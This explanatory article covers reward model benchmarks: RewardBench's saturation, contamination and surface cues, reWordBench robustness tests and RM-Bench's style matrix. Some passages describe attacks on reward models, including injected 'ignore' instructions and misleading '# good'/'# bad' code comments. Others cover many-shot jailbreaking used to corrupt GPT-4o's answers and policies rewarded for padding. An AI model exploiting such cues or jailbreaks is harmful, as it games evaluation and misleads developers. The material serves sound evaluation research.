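# The saturation of RewardBench and the harder reward model benchmarks that followed

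## What a reward model benchmark measures, and what saturation means

A reward model is a machine learning model that scores an answer to a prompt. The score is meant to reflect the answer's quality or people's preference for it. Developers use these scores to train language models, so a fault in the reward model can carry over to the language model. RewardBench, which the Allen Institute for AI and its collaborators released in March 2024, was the first widely used benchmark and public leaderboard for reward models. Its top score rose from about 81% to 95% within roughly a year, and several research groups built harder tests. Whether those tests were an improvement depends on what a benchmark score measures and how high it can go.

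### Training on preference pairs

Developers train a reward model on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Annotators pick the better of two answers, though in some datasets an automatic check or another language model picks instead. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced RewardBench, describes the usual method. Developers copy an existing language model, add a linear layer that outputs a single number, and train the model on the pairs so that chosen answers score higher than rejected ones.

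The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters here. Adding 10 to both would leave the probability unchanged, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own. Training looks for the parameters that make the annotators' actual choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the average, over all pairs, of

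$$\text{loss} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right)$$

Suppose the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The model's probability for the annotator's choice is e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.5), or about 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the probability drops to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer one answer, the best-fitting score difference is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so a small margin is the correct output for a contested pair.

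Reward models have two main uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model, called the policy model, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm changes the policy model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats many times. In best-of-N sampling, the policy model generates N answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the parameters. Best-of-N sampling only requires the reward model to rank the right answer first in a short list. RLHF also depends on the size of the score differences, and training pushes the policy model towards whatever earns a high score, including answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

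The model described so far, which outputs one number per answer, is a scalar reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a policy model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but the trained model still defines an implicit reward. To compute it, developers divide the answer's probability under the trained model by its probability under the starting model, take the logarithm, and multiply by a constant. A generative judge is a language model that developers prompt to pick the better answer or rate a single one.

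### What the score counts

The most direct test of a reward model is to run RLHF with it and examine the resulting policy model. That requires a full training run for every candidate, and the result also depends on the rest of the training setup. Benchmarks avoid this by having the reward model score both answers in preference pairs with trusted labels. The model wins a pair when it scores the chosen answer higher, and pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs it wins. Guessing gives 50%, so an accuracy of 75% is halfway between guessing and a perfect score. Accuracy ignores the size of the margin, so a win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 5.

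A best-of-N test compares one correct answer with several wrong ones, and the reward model passes an item only if it scores the correct answer highest. With four answers, random guessing gives 25%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses this format partly because the lower baseline leaves more room for improvement, and partly because scores on hard items are less likely to fall to the level of guessing.

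Some of the drop that follows such a change of format occurs because a reward model must rank the correct answer above every wrong one to pass an item. Suppose a model ranks the correct answer above a wrong one in 90% of individual comparisons. With three wrong answers per item, its pass rate can range from 70%, if its failures never fall in the same item, to 90%, if they always occur together. A lower score on a four-answer test therefore does not by itself show that the answers are harder to tell apart.

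### Headroom, label noise and standard error

Headroom is the distance between the best current score and the highest attainable score. That maximum is usually below 100%, because some of the labels are wrong. If 5% of the pairs in a benchmark are mislabeled, a reward model that ranks every pair correctly will score 95%. A model that scores 97% must have matched some of the wrong labels.

Label noise here includes disagreement as well as error. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer one answer and the benchmark records the choice of a single annotator, no reward model can match that label more than 70% of the time on average. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) makes a more general version of this point for text generation. It defines a reliability ceiling as the fraction of the uncertainty about the target output that the prompt removes, and proves that no model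 of any size can exceed it. The shortfall has a resolvable part, which extra context such as the user's style preferences would remove, and a subjective part, which no context would remove because the right output has no fixed value. The ceiling is a share of information, so it does not convert directly into a percentage of preference pairs. Disagreement over preference pairs can still be divided in the same way, since better instructions to annotators can settle some disputed pairs but not others.

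Then there is sampling error. A benchmark is one sample of the questions its builders might have used, and another sample would have given a slightly different accuracy. For an accuracy p on n items, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The four core sections of RewardBench contain 2,985 pairs. If these are pooled, the standard error for a model with 95% accuracy is 0.4 percentage points. The standard error of the published score is somewhat larger because that score averages over sections of unequal size. For the pooled difference between two models at this accuracy, the standard error is about 0.56 points, so a gap of less than 1.1 points could easily be chance. Comparing the models pair by pair can detect smaller gaps, since both are tested on the same pairs, but a leaderboard that shows only totals doesn't provide the data to do this.

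The standard error shrinks as scores rise, but the gap to a perfect score shrinks faster. At 81%, the standard error is 0.7 points, so a model with that score is about 26 standard errors below a perfect score. A model at 95% is fewer than 13 below. If label noise puts the attainable score at 97%, the model at 95% is about 5 standard errors below that limit.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when its top scores are so close to the highest attainable score that it no longer separates the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation more formally, and requires both that the top models be statistically indistinguishable and that the best score be approaching the benchmark's ceiling. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls this stagnation, which better models may end. Slides with the same title (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026) give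 the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test on which models clustered well below the ceiling until new kinds of model arrived.

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index of exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth scores on a leaderboard divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. They call an index of at least 0.7 high and one of at least 0.9 very high. Of the 60 language model benchmarks they examined, 29 had high or very high saturation.

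The count of 29 depends on one choice in the formula. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items, n, instead of n itself, so that the size of the test set does not dominate the result. A test with 500 questions then counts as if it had about 22. For MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems on which the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, the index is 0.92. The ordinary standard error, which uses n, would give the same scores an index of about 0.14, in the study's "low" band. Using n throughout could only reduce the count.

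Akhtar and colleagues include RewardBench among their 60 benchmarks, but they do not state its saturation level in the text, and their worked examples cover five other tests. Under their formula, if the top five models scored near 95%, RewardBench would count as highly saturated when less than about 2.5 points separated the first from the fifth. With the ordinary standard error, the gap would have to be under about a third of a point. The same leaderboard can therefore count as highly saturated under their formula but not with the ordinary standard error, which seems the better guide to whether two scores really differ.

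The index also handles the second condition poorly. It uses the best observed score in place of the ceiling, so it cannot distinguish a finished test from one on which all current models are stuck. LiveBench, a regularly updated general benchmark, has an index of 0.99, although its top scores are around 79%. Majumdar sorted benchmarks by type of task and found that nearly all the writing benchmarks were highly saturated, most of them with top scores well below the maximum, while the highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores. One would expect this pattern if taste limits the attainable score in writing, or if current models share a weakness there. Only an independent estimate of the label noise can show which explanation is right.

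The study also found that hiding the test data gave no measurable protection against saturation, but only a handful of the 60 benchmarks had private data, too few to show whether it helps. Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated, which partly follows from the formula, because a larger test set has a smaller standard error.

Saturation may mean that the models have mastered the task, if the labels are sound and the items cover the skill, as Akhtar and colleagues point out. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, a saturated test may still serve as a coarse filter, though it becomes less reliable for ranking the top models. For example, a reward model that scores 70% where others score 95% has a real problem.

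What a score shows also depends on how the model achieved it. Schmon argues in *Measuring the Ruler* that a benchmark supports a claim about a capability only if someone has validated the benchmark for that system, so the same benchmark can support different conclusions about systems with different optimisation histories. For reward models, the clearest example is contamination, an overlap between a benchmark's items and a model's training data. If two reward models both score 95% but one was trained on close copies of the test pairs, only the other's score would be a useful guide to performance on new prompts.

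### Testing before March 2024

Before RewardBench, researchers mostly tested reward models on preference pairs from earlier RLHF projects that they had kept out of training. Lambert and colleagues name Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and OpenAI's Learning to Summarize data as typical sources. Annotator disagreement limited accuracy on these sets to 60–70%, a figure they take from Wang and colleagues. Several newer preference datasets, including UltraFeedback and Nectar, had no test set. Other evaluations, such as MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, compared finished chat models, so they tested reward models only indirectly.

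The 60 to 70% figure is probably a soft limit. Suppose annotators split 80 to 20 on every pair. Two annotators drawn at random will agree 68% of the time, but a reward model that always picks the majority's choice will match a single annotator's label 80% of the time. A good model can therefore score above a ceiling inferred from agreement between annotators. The scores that Lambert and colleagues report are consistent with this. The six open reward models with the highest overall scores in their table averaged between 71.4% and 75.3% on four older test sets, though the 60 to 70% figure may not apply equally to all four.

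The overall RewardBench scores of those six models, however, ranged from 79.3% to 89.0%, and the model with the lowest overall score had the highest average on the older sets. Held-out preference data was mostly no longer useful for ranking good reward models, even though about a quarter of the models' choices still counted as wrong. Lambert and colleagues responded by building pairs in which one response is worse for a reason that can be checked, such as a bug in the code or a false statement. They write that a good reward model will choose correctly on such pairs 100% of the time, so the attainable score is near 100% if the labels are right.

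## 2024 to mid-2025: the top score climbs past 95%

RewardBench divides its 2,985 pairs into four sections. Chat (358 pairs) pairs answers from strong models with clearly weaker ones. Chat Hard (456) contains trick questions and rejected answers that look good but miss what the prompt asked for. Safety (740) tests whether a reward model favours refusals of dangerous requests without also favouring refusals of harmless ones. Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct mathematics and code with flawed versions. Its 447 mathematics pairs have the same total weight as its 984 code pairs. The overall score is the unweighted average of the four section scores, so a single Chat pair has more than five times the weight of a code pair.

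At first the total also included a fifth section, Prior Sets, which contained the older human preference data and counted at half weight. Developers soon left it out of their comparisons, which raised the leaders' totals by one to three points. The table gives four-section totals throughout.

| Date | Model | Total | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Starling-RM-34B | 82.7 | 96.9 | 57.2 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
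| By June 2024 | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.8 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |
| 12 June 2024 | Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.0 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 |
| September 2024 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (v0.1) | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| 1 October 2024 | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |
| October 2024 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |
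| December 2024 | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 96.6 | 91.0 | 93.6 | 99.1 |
| July 2025 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.8 | – | – | – | – |

Lambert and colleagues published the first two totals as 81.4 and 89.0, with Prior Sets included. The chipmaker NVIDIA built both Nemotron models. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reported the score of the first, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reported the score of the second, which then ranked first among more than 140 models. The Skywork figures for 2024 come from *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), and the INF-ORM figures come from the model card by INF, the company that trained it. The 97.8 appears in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (Wang, 2025), an essay by Zhilin Wang, the lead author of both NVIDIA papers.

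The starting figure of 81% applies to open models only. By June 2024 the leaderboard also listed a closed Cohere model, dated March 2024, at 87.1. The climb from that score to INF-ORM's was 8 points.

Leaving out Prior Sets also widened Nemotron-4-340B-Reward's lead in June. It scored 67.4 on that section, against 74.3 for ArmoRM and 71.4 for Starling-RM-34B. Under the original weighting, it would have led ArmoRM by 0.3 points (89.3 to 89.0) instead of 1.2.

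### Where the gain came from

The total score rose by 12.4 points between Starling-RM-34B and INF-ORM, and most of the gain came from Chat Hard. Chat Hard contributed 8.5 points, Reasoning 2.7 and Safety 1.4. Chat, where Starling-RM-34B already scored 96.9, fell very slightly.

Several developers published comparisons in which they changed one main ingredient and kept the others roughly fixed.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Totals |
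|---|---|---|
| Training data: HelpSteer, HH-RLHF, Open Assistant, HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 70B | 66.1, 73.9, 79.1, 88.8 |
| Base model: Llama 3 70B, Nemotron-4 340B | HelpSteer2 ratings | 88.8, 92.0 |
| Base model: Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | HelpSteer2 ratings | 88.8, 92.4 |
| Training data: 700,000 pairs, 378,000 pairs, 80,000 pairs | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 86.9, 91.8, 92.5 |
| Training data: 700,000 pairs, 378,000 pairs, 80,000 pairs | Gemma 2 27B Instruct | 88.1, 92.6, 93.8 |
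| Loss function and starting point | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 91.5 to 94.1 |

A stronger base model adds about three or four points here. Size matters less than one might expect, since a newer 70-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than the 340-billion-parameter one on the same ratings. The top score did not require a large or recent base model either, as the July 2025 leader has 8 billion parameters and starts from a model about a year old.

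The training data made a larger difference. With Llama 3 70B as the base, the choice among four datasets changed the total score by almost 23 points. The best, HelpSteer2, contains only about 10,000 response pairs, but Wang and colleagues had at least three people rate each response and discarded about half of the ratings they collected.

Liu and colleagues present their result as one of quality over quantity, but their figures only partly support this, because most of the gain came from using different sources, before any filtering. Moving from the 700,000-pair mixture to their 378,000 pairs added between four and five points. Filtering those down to 80,000 added another 0.7 for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger. On Chat Hard, the smaller model rose from 67.3 to 84.5 with the new sources and to 87.3 after filtering.

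The final selection has 81,973 pairs. HelpSteer2 supplied 7,221 of them and WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, 6,709. OffsetBias supplied 8,504 pairs in which the rejected answer is well written but contains a specific error, similar to many Chat Hard items. The other 59,539 pairs come from Magpie, a family of datasets in which language models wrote both the prompts and the answers. ArmoRM, the leader in early June, had scored the Magpie answers, and those scores determined which answers counted as chosen. About 73% of the September leader's training labels therefore came from ArmoRM.

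INF trained INF-ORM on the cleaned Skywork pairs, using GPT-4o to grade how much better each chosen answer was than the rejected one on a three-level scale. INF then multiplied each pair's loss by 1, 3 or 10, depending on its grade, a method adapted from *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Two models trained this way scored 94.3 and 94.4, no better than Skywork's v0.2. Averaging their parameters produced a model that scored 95.1.

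It is harder to establish whether developers chose data with the leaderboard in mind. Skywork's mixture closely matches RewardBench's sections. OffsetBias suits Chat Hard, WildGuardMix suits Safety, and nearly two thirds of the selected Magpie pairs concern mathematics or code. Liu and colleagues give an innocent reason, that developers want RLHF to improve these abilities. But they also used RewardBench to compare datasets and loss functions, and they close by stressing the need for "precise alignment between datasets and evaluation criteria".

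The same report describes two further rounds of selection. Training on a subset of 66,000 pairs raised the 27-billion-parameter model's score to 96.3, and adding back 20,000 discarded Magpie pairs raised it to 96.8. These results came in October 2024, two months before INF-ORM reached 95.1. Skywork held the models back for further testing, and Liu and colleagues wrote that they could not tell whether the scores reflected overfitting or a better reward signal. Data selection alone raised the score two and a half points over v0.2, with the same base model, which shows how strongly the score depends on the choice of training pairs. Zhilin Wang, who works for a competitor, concludes that the Skywork team knew how to select data to do well on the benchmark, and the scores support this. He adds that intention is difficult to pinpoint.

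### Skywork-Reward and the overlapping prompts

Soon after Skywork-Reward took first place, Nathan Lambert, the first author of the RewardBench paper, reported in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination* that the model's training set overlapped with the benchmark. The overlap was mainly in Magpie Ultra, a subset whose prompts were generated by Llama 3.1 405B. In the Magpie method, a chat model is given an empty conversation template and fills in the user's prompt. The model may reproduce prompts it saw often enough in training. Lambert thought Meta had probably trained Llama on some of the RewardBench prompts, several of which also appear in popular training sets such as Alpaca.

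His script searched for runs of seven or more words that appeared in both a RewardBench prompt and a training prompt. It found matches for 673 RewardBench prompts, or 23% of the benchmark. Of these, 530 were in the Reasoning section, including 233 of the 447 mathematics prompts. In each of the other three sections, only about a tenth of the prompts had a match.

Skywork then removed 4,957 pairs from the Magpie Ultra subset, according to its dataset card for *Skywork Reward Preference 80K*, which the site 5radar reposted. This cut the full dataset by about 6%, leaving version 0.2 with about 77,000 pairs. When Liu and colleagues retrained the two models on this version, the larger model's score rose from 93.8 to 94.3 and the smaller model's from 92.5 to 93.1.

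The retraining makes it unlikely that the removed pairs had raised the scores by several points, but it does not prove that the overlap had lowered them. The sections moved inconsistently, with Chat Hard falling by 1.5 points in the larger model and rising by 1.1 in the smaller. Each comparison also rests on one training run per version, and the team introduced a validation set to decide when to stop training.

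Version 0.2 still overlapped with RewardBench. The number of matching training prompts fell from 5,402 to 445, but the number of RewardBench prompts with at least one match fell only from 673 to 460. Liu and colleagues also tried removing every remaining match and report virtually identical results.

The effect was plausibly so small because the script compares only prompts. A reward model that has seen a prompt in training still has to rank two answers it may never have seen, and the training labels for that prompt came from ArmoRM. Seven shared words can also be a stock opening, such as an instruction to act as some character.

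Two other comparisons suggest the same thing. The 700,000-pair mixture matched 800 RewardBench prompts, more than Skywork's data did, yet the models trained on it scored five or six points lower. Matching prompts did make up a smaller share of that mixture, however. Chat Hard, the category behind most of the score increase, also had few matches.

Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward is also a useful check because NVIDIA trained it without the Skywork pairs. Its data came from human annotators, and over 95% of the prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. The HelpSteer2 team had filtered out prompts containing code, yet the model scored 94.1 overall and 98.1 on Reasoning.

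If Meta did train Llama 3.1 on RewardBench prompts, reward models built on it inherit that exposure, and cleaning the preference pairs cannot remove it. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and INF-ORM are both built on Llama 3.1. Skywork's larger model, which is built on Google's Gemma 2, also scored 98.1 on Reasoning, so a model can reach such a score without exposure through Llama.

### Surface cues and reWordBench

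Formatting could also explain a high score on Reasoning. In every mathematics pair, the chosen solution boxes its final answer with the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`, while the rejected solution gives its answer under the heading "# Answer". A program that looked only for the box would get all 447 pairs right without doing any mathematics. These pairs make up an eighth of the total score, so going from guesswork to a perfect score on them adds 6.25 points. There may be other giveaways, because the chosen solutions are reference answers and a language model wrote the rejected ones.

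In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) at Meta and MIT pointed out this cue and tested whether reward models rely on it. They applied 28 transformations to RewardBench items, each meant to preserve the meaning of the texts or at least the ranking of the two answers. Some follow fixed templates, such as adding extra quotation marks. Others imitate natural noise, such as typos, speech recognition errors and paraphrases. The rest target code, mathematics or safety items, and one of these swaps the two answer formats in mathematics.

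They tested seven scalar reward models and three generative judges that were near the top of the leaderboard on 2 December 2024. For each transformation, they measured the drop in pairwise accuracy on the items it applies to. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three of the models before and after eight of the transformations.

| Change | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | InternLM2-20B-Reward | Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B |
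|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92 → 91 | 89 → 89 | 93 → 92 |
| One word deleted from each text | 91 → 89 | 88 → 86 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
| Letters replaced by lookalike characters | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 92 → 59 |
| Chosen answer quoted before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91 → 82 | 92 → 83 | 95 → 81 |
| Mathematics answer formats swapped | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 |
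| Comment "# bad" on every line of both programs | 93 → 93 | 96 → 94 | 99 → 99 |
| Comment "# bad" on the correct program, "# good" on the faulty one | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 |

The format swap is the cleanest of these tests because it changes one known cue and leaves the mathematics alone. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model lost about 22 points, which would lower its RewardBench total by a little under three. The cue probably contributed less than that to the original score, since the swap puts the box around the wrong answer instead of removing it. Without any cue, accuracy would presumably be between 73% and 95%.

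InternLM2-20B-Reward's score did not drop. A reward model can therefore score around 95% on these pairs without relying on whether the answer is boxed, but the original benchmark could not distinguish it from one that does. Reward models could also pick up a preference for boxed answers from mathematical training data, where they are a common convention, rather than from RewardBench.

The other large drops are harder to interpret. Llama 3 70B wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand. If a paraphrase blurs the subtle difference between two answers, a fall in accuracy is partly correct behaviour. Adding false comments to code is a deliberate attack, and the results show that such comments can mislead reward models, not that the models had memorised the benchmark. People cannot tell lookalike characters from the originals, but the model receives them as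 different symbols that it has rarely encountered in such positions.

Two of the baseline scores are also questionable. On the untransformed items, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 starts at 79% and QRM-Llama3.1-8B at 71%. Wu and colleagues explain that they average over all items, whereas RewardBench weights its sections. That cannot account for the gap, because the published section scores imply plain averages of at least 95% and 93% for these models. The test setup evidently differed from the leaderboard's, so the drops for these two models are best set aside. This affects the paper's opening illustration of brittleness, which uses the Skywork model.

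The scalar model with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations. That result also deserves somewhat less weight, because three of the seven models started at about 92% on the full set, so small changes in accuracy were enough to reorder them.

The most telling result comes from a training experiment. Wu and colleagues trained one reward model on HelpSteer2 in the standard way and another with an added penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. For an answer y with human rating s and paraphrase ỹ, the second model minimised the average of

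$$\left(r(x,y) - s\right)^2 + \alpha\left(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\right)^2$$

with α set to 10. The penalty roughly halved the loss of accuracy under transformation in Chat Hard, from 16.6 points to 8.7, and reduced it in Reasoning from 20.7 to 15.8. It also lowered accuracy on the original items in all four sections, and their average fell from about 84% to 80%.

The second model scored lower on RewardBench. But when each reward model picked the best of 64 answers from the same language model, a judge preferred the second model's picks in up to 59% of comparisons. The judge, Llama 3 70B Instruct, had also written the paraphrases used in training, so the test was not fully independent. The results were similar for answers of nearly equal length. PPE, a benchmark from October 2024, tests more directly how benchmark scores relate to training results.

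### Which leads are larger than chance

The pooled standard error of 0.4 points for a model at 95% was an approximation. The exact figure for the published total combines the errors of the four sections:

$$SE_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{4}\sqrt{SE_{\text{Chat}}^2 + SE_{\text{Chat Hard}}^2 + SE_{\text{Safety}}^2 + SE_{\text{Reasoning}}^2}$$

INF-ORM's standard errors are 0.96 points on Chat, 1.34 on Chat Hard, 0.90 on Safety and 0.27 on Reasoning. The Reasoning figure allows for the equal weighting of mathematics and code, assuming similar accuracy on both. The standard error of the overall score is 0.47 points, and Chat Hard contributes half of the variance.

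A second model near 94% has a standard error of about 0.5. Treating the two results as independent gives their difference a standard error of about 0.7, so a lead must exceed roughly 1.4 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. None of INF-ORM's leads over Skywork v0.2 (0.8 points), Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward (1.0) and Skywork v0.1 (1.3) is significant. The lead over Skywork v0.2 equals fewer than 15 Chat Hard pairs. In the December 2024 top ten on INF's model card, the first model is significantly ahead of only the fifth model and those below it. The second model, at 94.3, is not significantly ahead of the tenth, at 92.9.

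INF-ORM scored 3.1 points above Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, and the July 2025 score of 97.8 is another 2.7 points higher. That last gain is more than four standard errors, so sampling error cannot explain it, though data selection or contamination could.

A pair-by-pair comparison would lower these thresholds more the more often two models fail on the same pairs. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, a lead of about one point would be significant. INF-ORM's 0.8-point lead over Skywork v0.2 would be significant at a correlation of about 0.65 or more, which is conceivable for two models with nearly the same training data.

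Differences in software or averaging also cause some variation in scores. *HelpSteer2* reports a total of 90.8 for ArmoRM, while *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 90.4. Several of the gaps between successive leaders in late 2024 were no larger than this 0.4-point difference.

Rankings at the top also predict little about performance on other tasks. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compared five well-known reward models on safety, moral norms and ethical reasoning. INF-ORM had the highest RewardBench score of the five but came first in none of the three areas. Across 24 models of widely varying quality, however, RewardBench scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with accuracy on such labelled tasks, so the benchmark could still serve as a coarse filter.

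The room left above 95% depends on how many labels are wrong, and neither Liu and colleagues nor the model cards from INF and NVIDIA report how many pairs are mislabelled. The scores give a rough bound. If INF-ORM scored 99.1 on Reasoning by ranking answers correctly, at most about 1% of the labels there can be wrong, after weighting. By the same argument, the 97.8 score from July 2025 would limit errors across the benchmark to about 2%. The bound fails if a model has learned the wrong labels too, through contamination or training data with the same bias. INF-ORM failed on only about 113 pairs, 41 of them in Chat Hard, which is few enough to check by hand.

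There is some evidence of a shared bias in Chat Hard. The model card for NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward* divides the section into 280 pairs with human labels and 176 with labels that NVIDIA says came from GPT-4. Skywork v0.1 beat the NVIDIA model by 5.7 points on Chat Hard, or 26 pairs, about 23 of which were in the GPT-4 group.

NVIDIA attributes this to the OffsetBias pairs in Skywork's training data, which GPT-4 had also labelled. This explanation favours NVIDIA, and OffsetBias may have helped because its well-written but faulty answers resemble the test items. Lambert and colleagues also describe all RewardBench pairs as human-verified, which is hard to reconcile with how NVIDIA divides them. Even so, the two models differed by only about three of the 280 pairs with undisputed human labels.

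## October 2024: RM-Bench and the test of substance against style

A reward model can also get a RewardBench pair right by detecting which answer came from a stronger model. In many pairs, a strong language model wrote the chosen answer and a weaker one wrote the rejected answer. This makes the pairs easier to label, because the stronger model's answer is usually better. But strong models also tend to write longer and better formatted answers, so a reward model that favours this style will often choose correctly without assessing the content.

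Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) designed *RM-Bench* to prevent this shortcut. (The first author, Yantao Liu, is not the Liu of the Skywork paper.) In most pairs, the same model wrote both answers, and the error in the rejected one can be as small as a single word. Each answer comes in three styles, so a wrong answer can look more impressive than a right one.

The RM-Bench paper opens with an example question about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics. The scores in the example come from URM-LLaMa-3-8B, which ranked ninth on the benchmark.

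| Answer | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence saying that the cat illustrates quantum superposition | Yes | 4.48 |
| The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" | No | 4.47 |
| The wrong sentence plus a closing clause on the paradoxes of quantum mechanics | No | 4.66 |

The wrong term lowered the answer's score by 0.01 points, while seven words of padding raised it by 0.19. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the correct answer would beat the short wrong one just over 50% of the time and the padded one about 46% of the time. A policy model trained on such scores would receive far more reward for padding its answers than for getting the physics right.

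### Building the pairs

RM-Bench covers roughly the same ground as RewardBench.

| Part | Source of prompts | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | AlpacaEval | GPT-4o's answer | The same answer with an injected factual error | 183 |
| Code | HumanEvalPack | GPT-4o program that passes unit tests | GPT-4o program that fails them | 228 |
| Mathematics | MATH | GPT-4o solution with the right result | GPT-4o solution with a wrong result | 529 |
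| Safety: should answer | XSTest | GPT-4o's answer | Refusal by GPT-4o under over-cautious instructions | 157 |
| Safety: should refuse | XSTest, Do-Not-Answer, refusal prompts from RewardBench | GPT-4o's refusal | Harmful answer from an uncensored Llama 3.1 8B | 284 |

For chat, Liu and colleagues kept only the 519 AlpacaEval prompts that called for factual knowledge. They used many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long series of examples leads a model to continue a pattern it might otherwise refuse, to get errors into GPT-4o's answers. Their prompt contains 23 examples of corrupted sentences, one of which gives the human knee three cruciate ligaments instead of two. Annotators then checked that the chosen answer was true and that the rejected one contained the error, and only about a third of the prompts passed.

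The incorrect code and mathematics answers in RM-Bench are GPT-4o's real attempts at the prompts. GPT-4o answered each prompt several times, and its answers were checked using unit tests or known results. Prompts that it always or never answered correctly were removed, so the remaining problems are near the limit of its ability. This kind of error also occurs in RLHF, where a policy model solves some problems only some of the time.

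The should-refuse items depart from RM-Bench's design because their two answers come from models of different strength, the arrangement the benchmark was meant to replace. A refusal is obviously different from harmful instructions, and the other safety items also pair an answer with a refusal, though GPT-4o wrote both. As a result, safety scores are much higher than scores in the other domains.

GPT-4o's original answers are usually long and use Markdown, a markup for headings, bold text and lists. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the Markdown to make a plain long version, then summarise the plain version to make a short one. In chat, the three versions of the chosen answer average 423, 351 and 40 tokens (words or pieces of words). In code they average 664, 628 and 503, so their lengths differ much less.

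The rewriting introduces some noise. The long rejected answers in chat are about 16% longer than the chosen ones, which leaves a small length cue even between answers of the same style. A summary can also drop the sentence that contained the error, which would leave the pair without a wrong answer. The chat checks that Liu and colleagues describe in detail cover the original answers rather than the summaries.

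### The style matrix

Each prompt has three chosen and three rejected answers, which gives nine comparisons. Style 1 is short, style 2 is long, and style 3 is long with Markdown. Let A_ij be the share of prompts on which the reward model scores the chosen answer in style i above the rejected answer in style j. These nine shares form a 3 by 3 matrix whose cells fall into three groups.

| | Rejected: short | Rejected: long | Rejected: long with Markdown |
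|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: short** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Chosen: long** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Chosen: long with Markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

The three accuracies are the averages of these groups:

$$\text{Easy} = \frac{A_{21}+A_{31}+A_{32}}{3}, \qquad \text{Normal} = \frac{A_{11}+A_{22}+A_{33}}{3}, \qquad \text{Hard} = \frac{A_{12}+A_{13}+A_{23}}{3}$$

The correct answer has the more elaborate style in easy comparisons, the same style as the wrong answer in normal ones, and the less elaborate style in hard ones. A reward model that always picked the more elaborate answer, and guessed when the styles matched, would score 100% on easy, 50% on normal and 0% on hard, averaging 50%. A model that ignored style would score about the same on all three. The gap between easy and hard accuracy therefore measures how much style affects the model's choices, while normal accuracy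 is the better measure of whether it detects errors.

The overall score is the average of the three accuracies across the four domains, with each domain weighted equally. In the launch results, the two parts of the safety domain are also weighted equally.

### Results at launch

Liu and colleagues published full results for 36 reward models. The table shows the top three and four others with instructive profiles.

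| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 70.0 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
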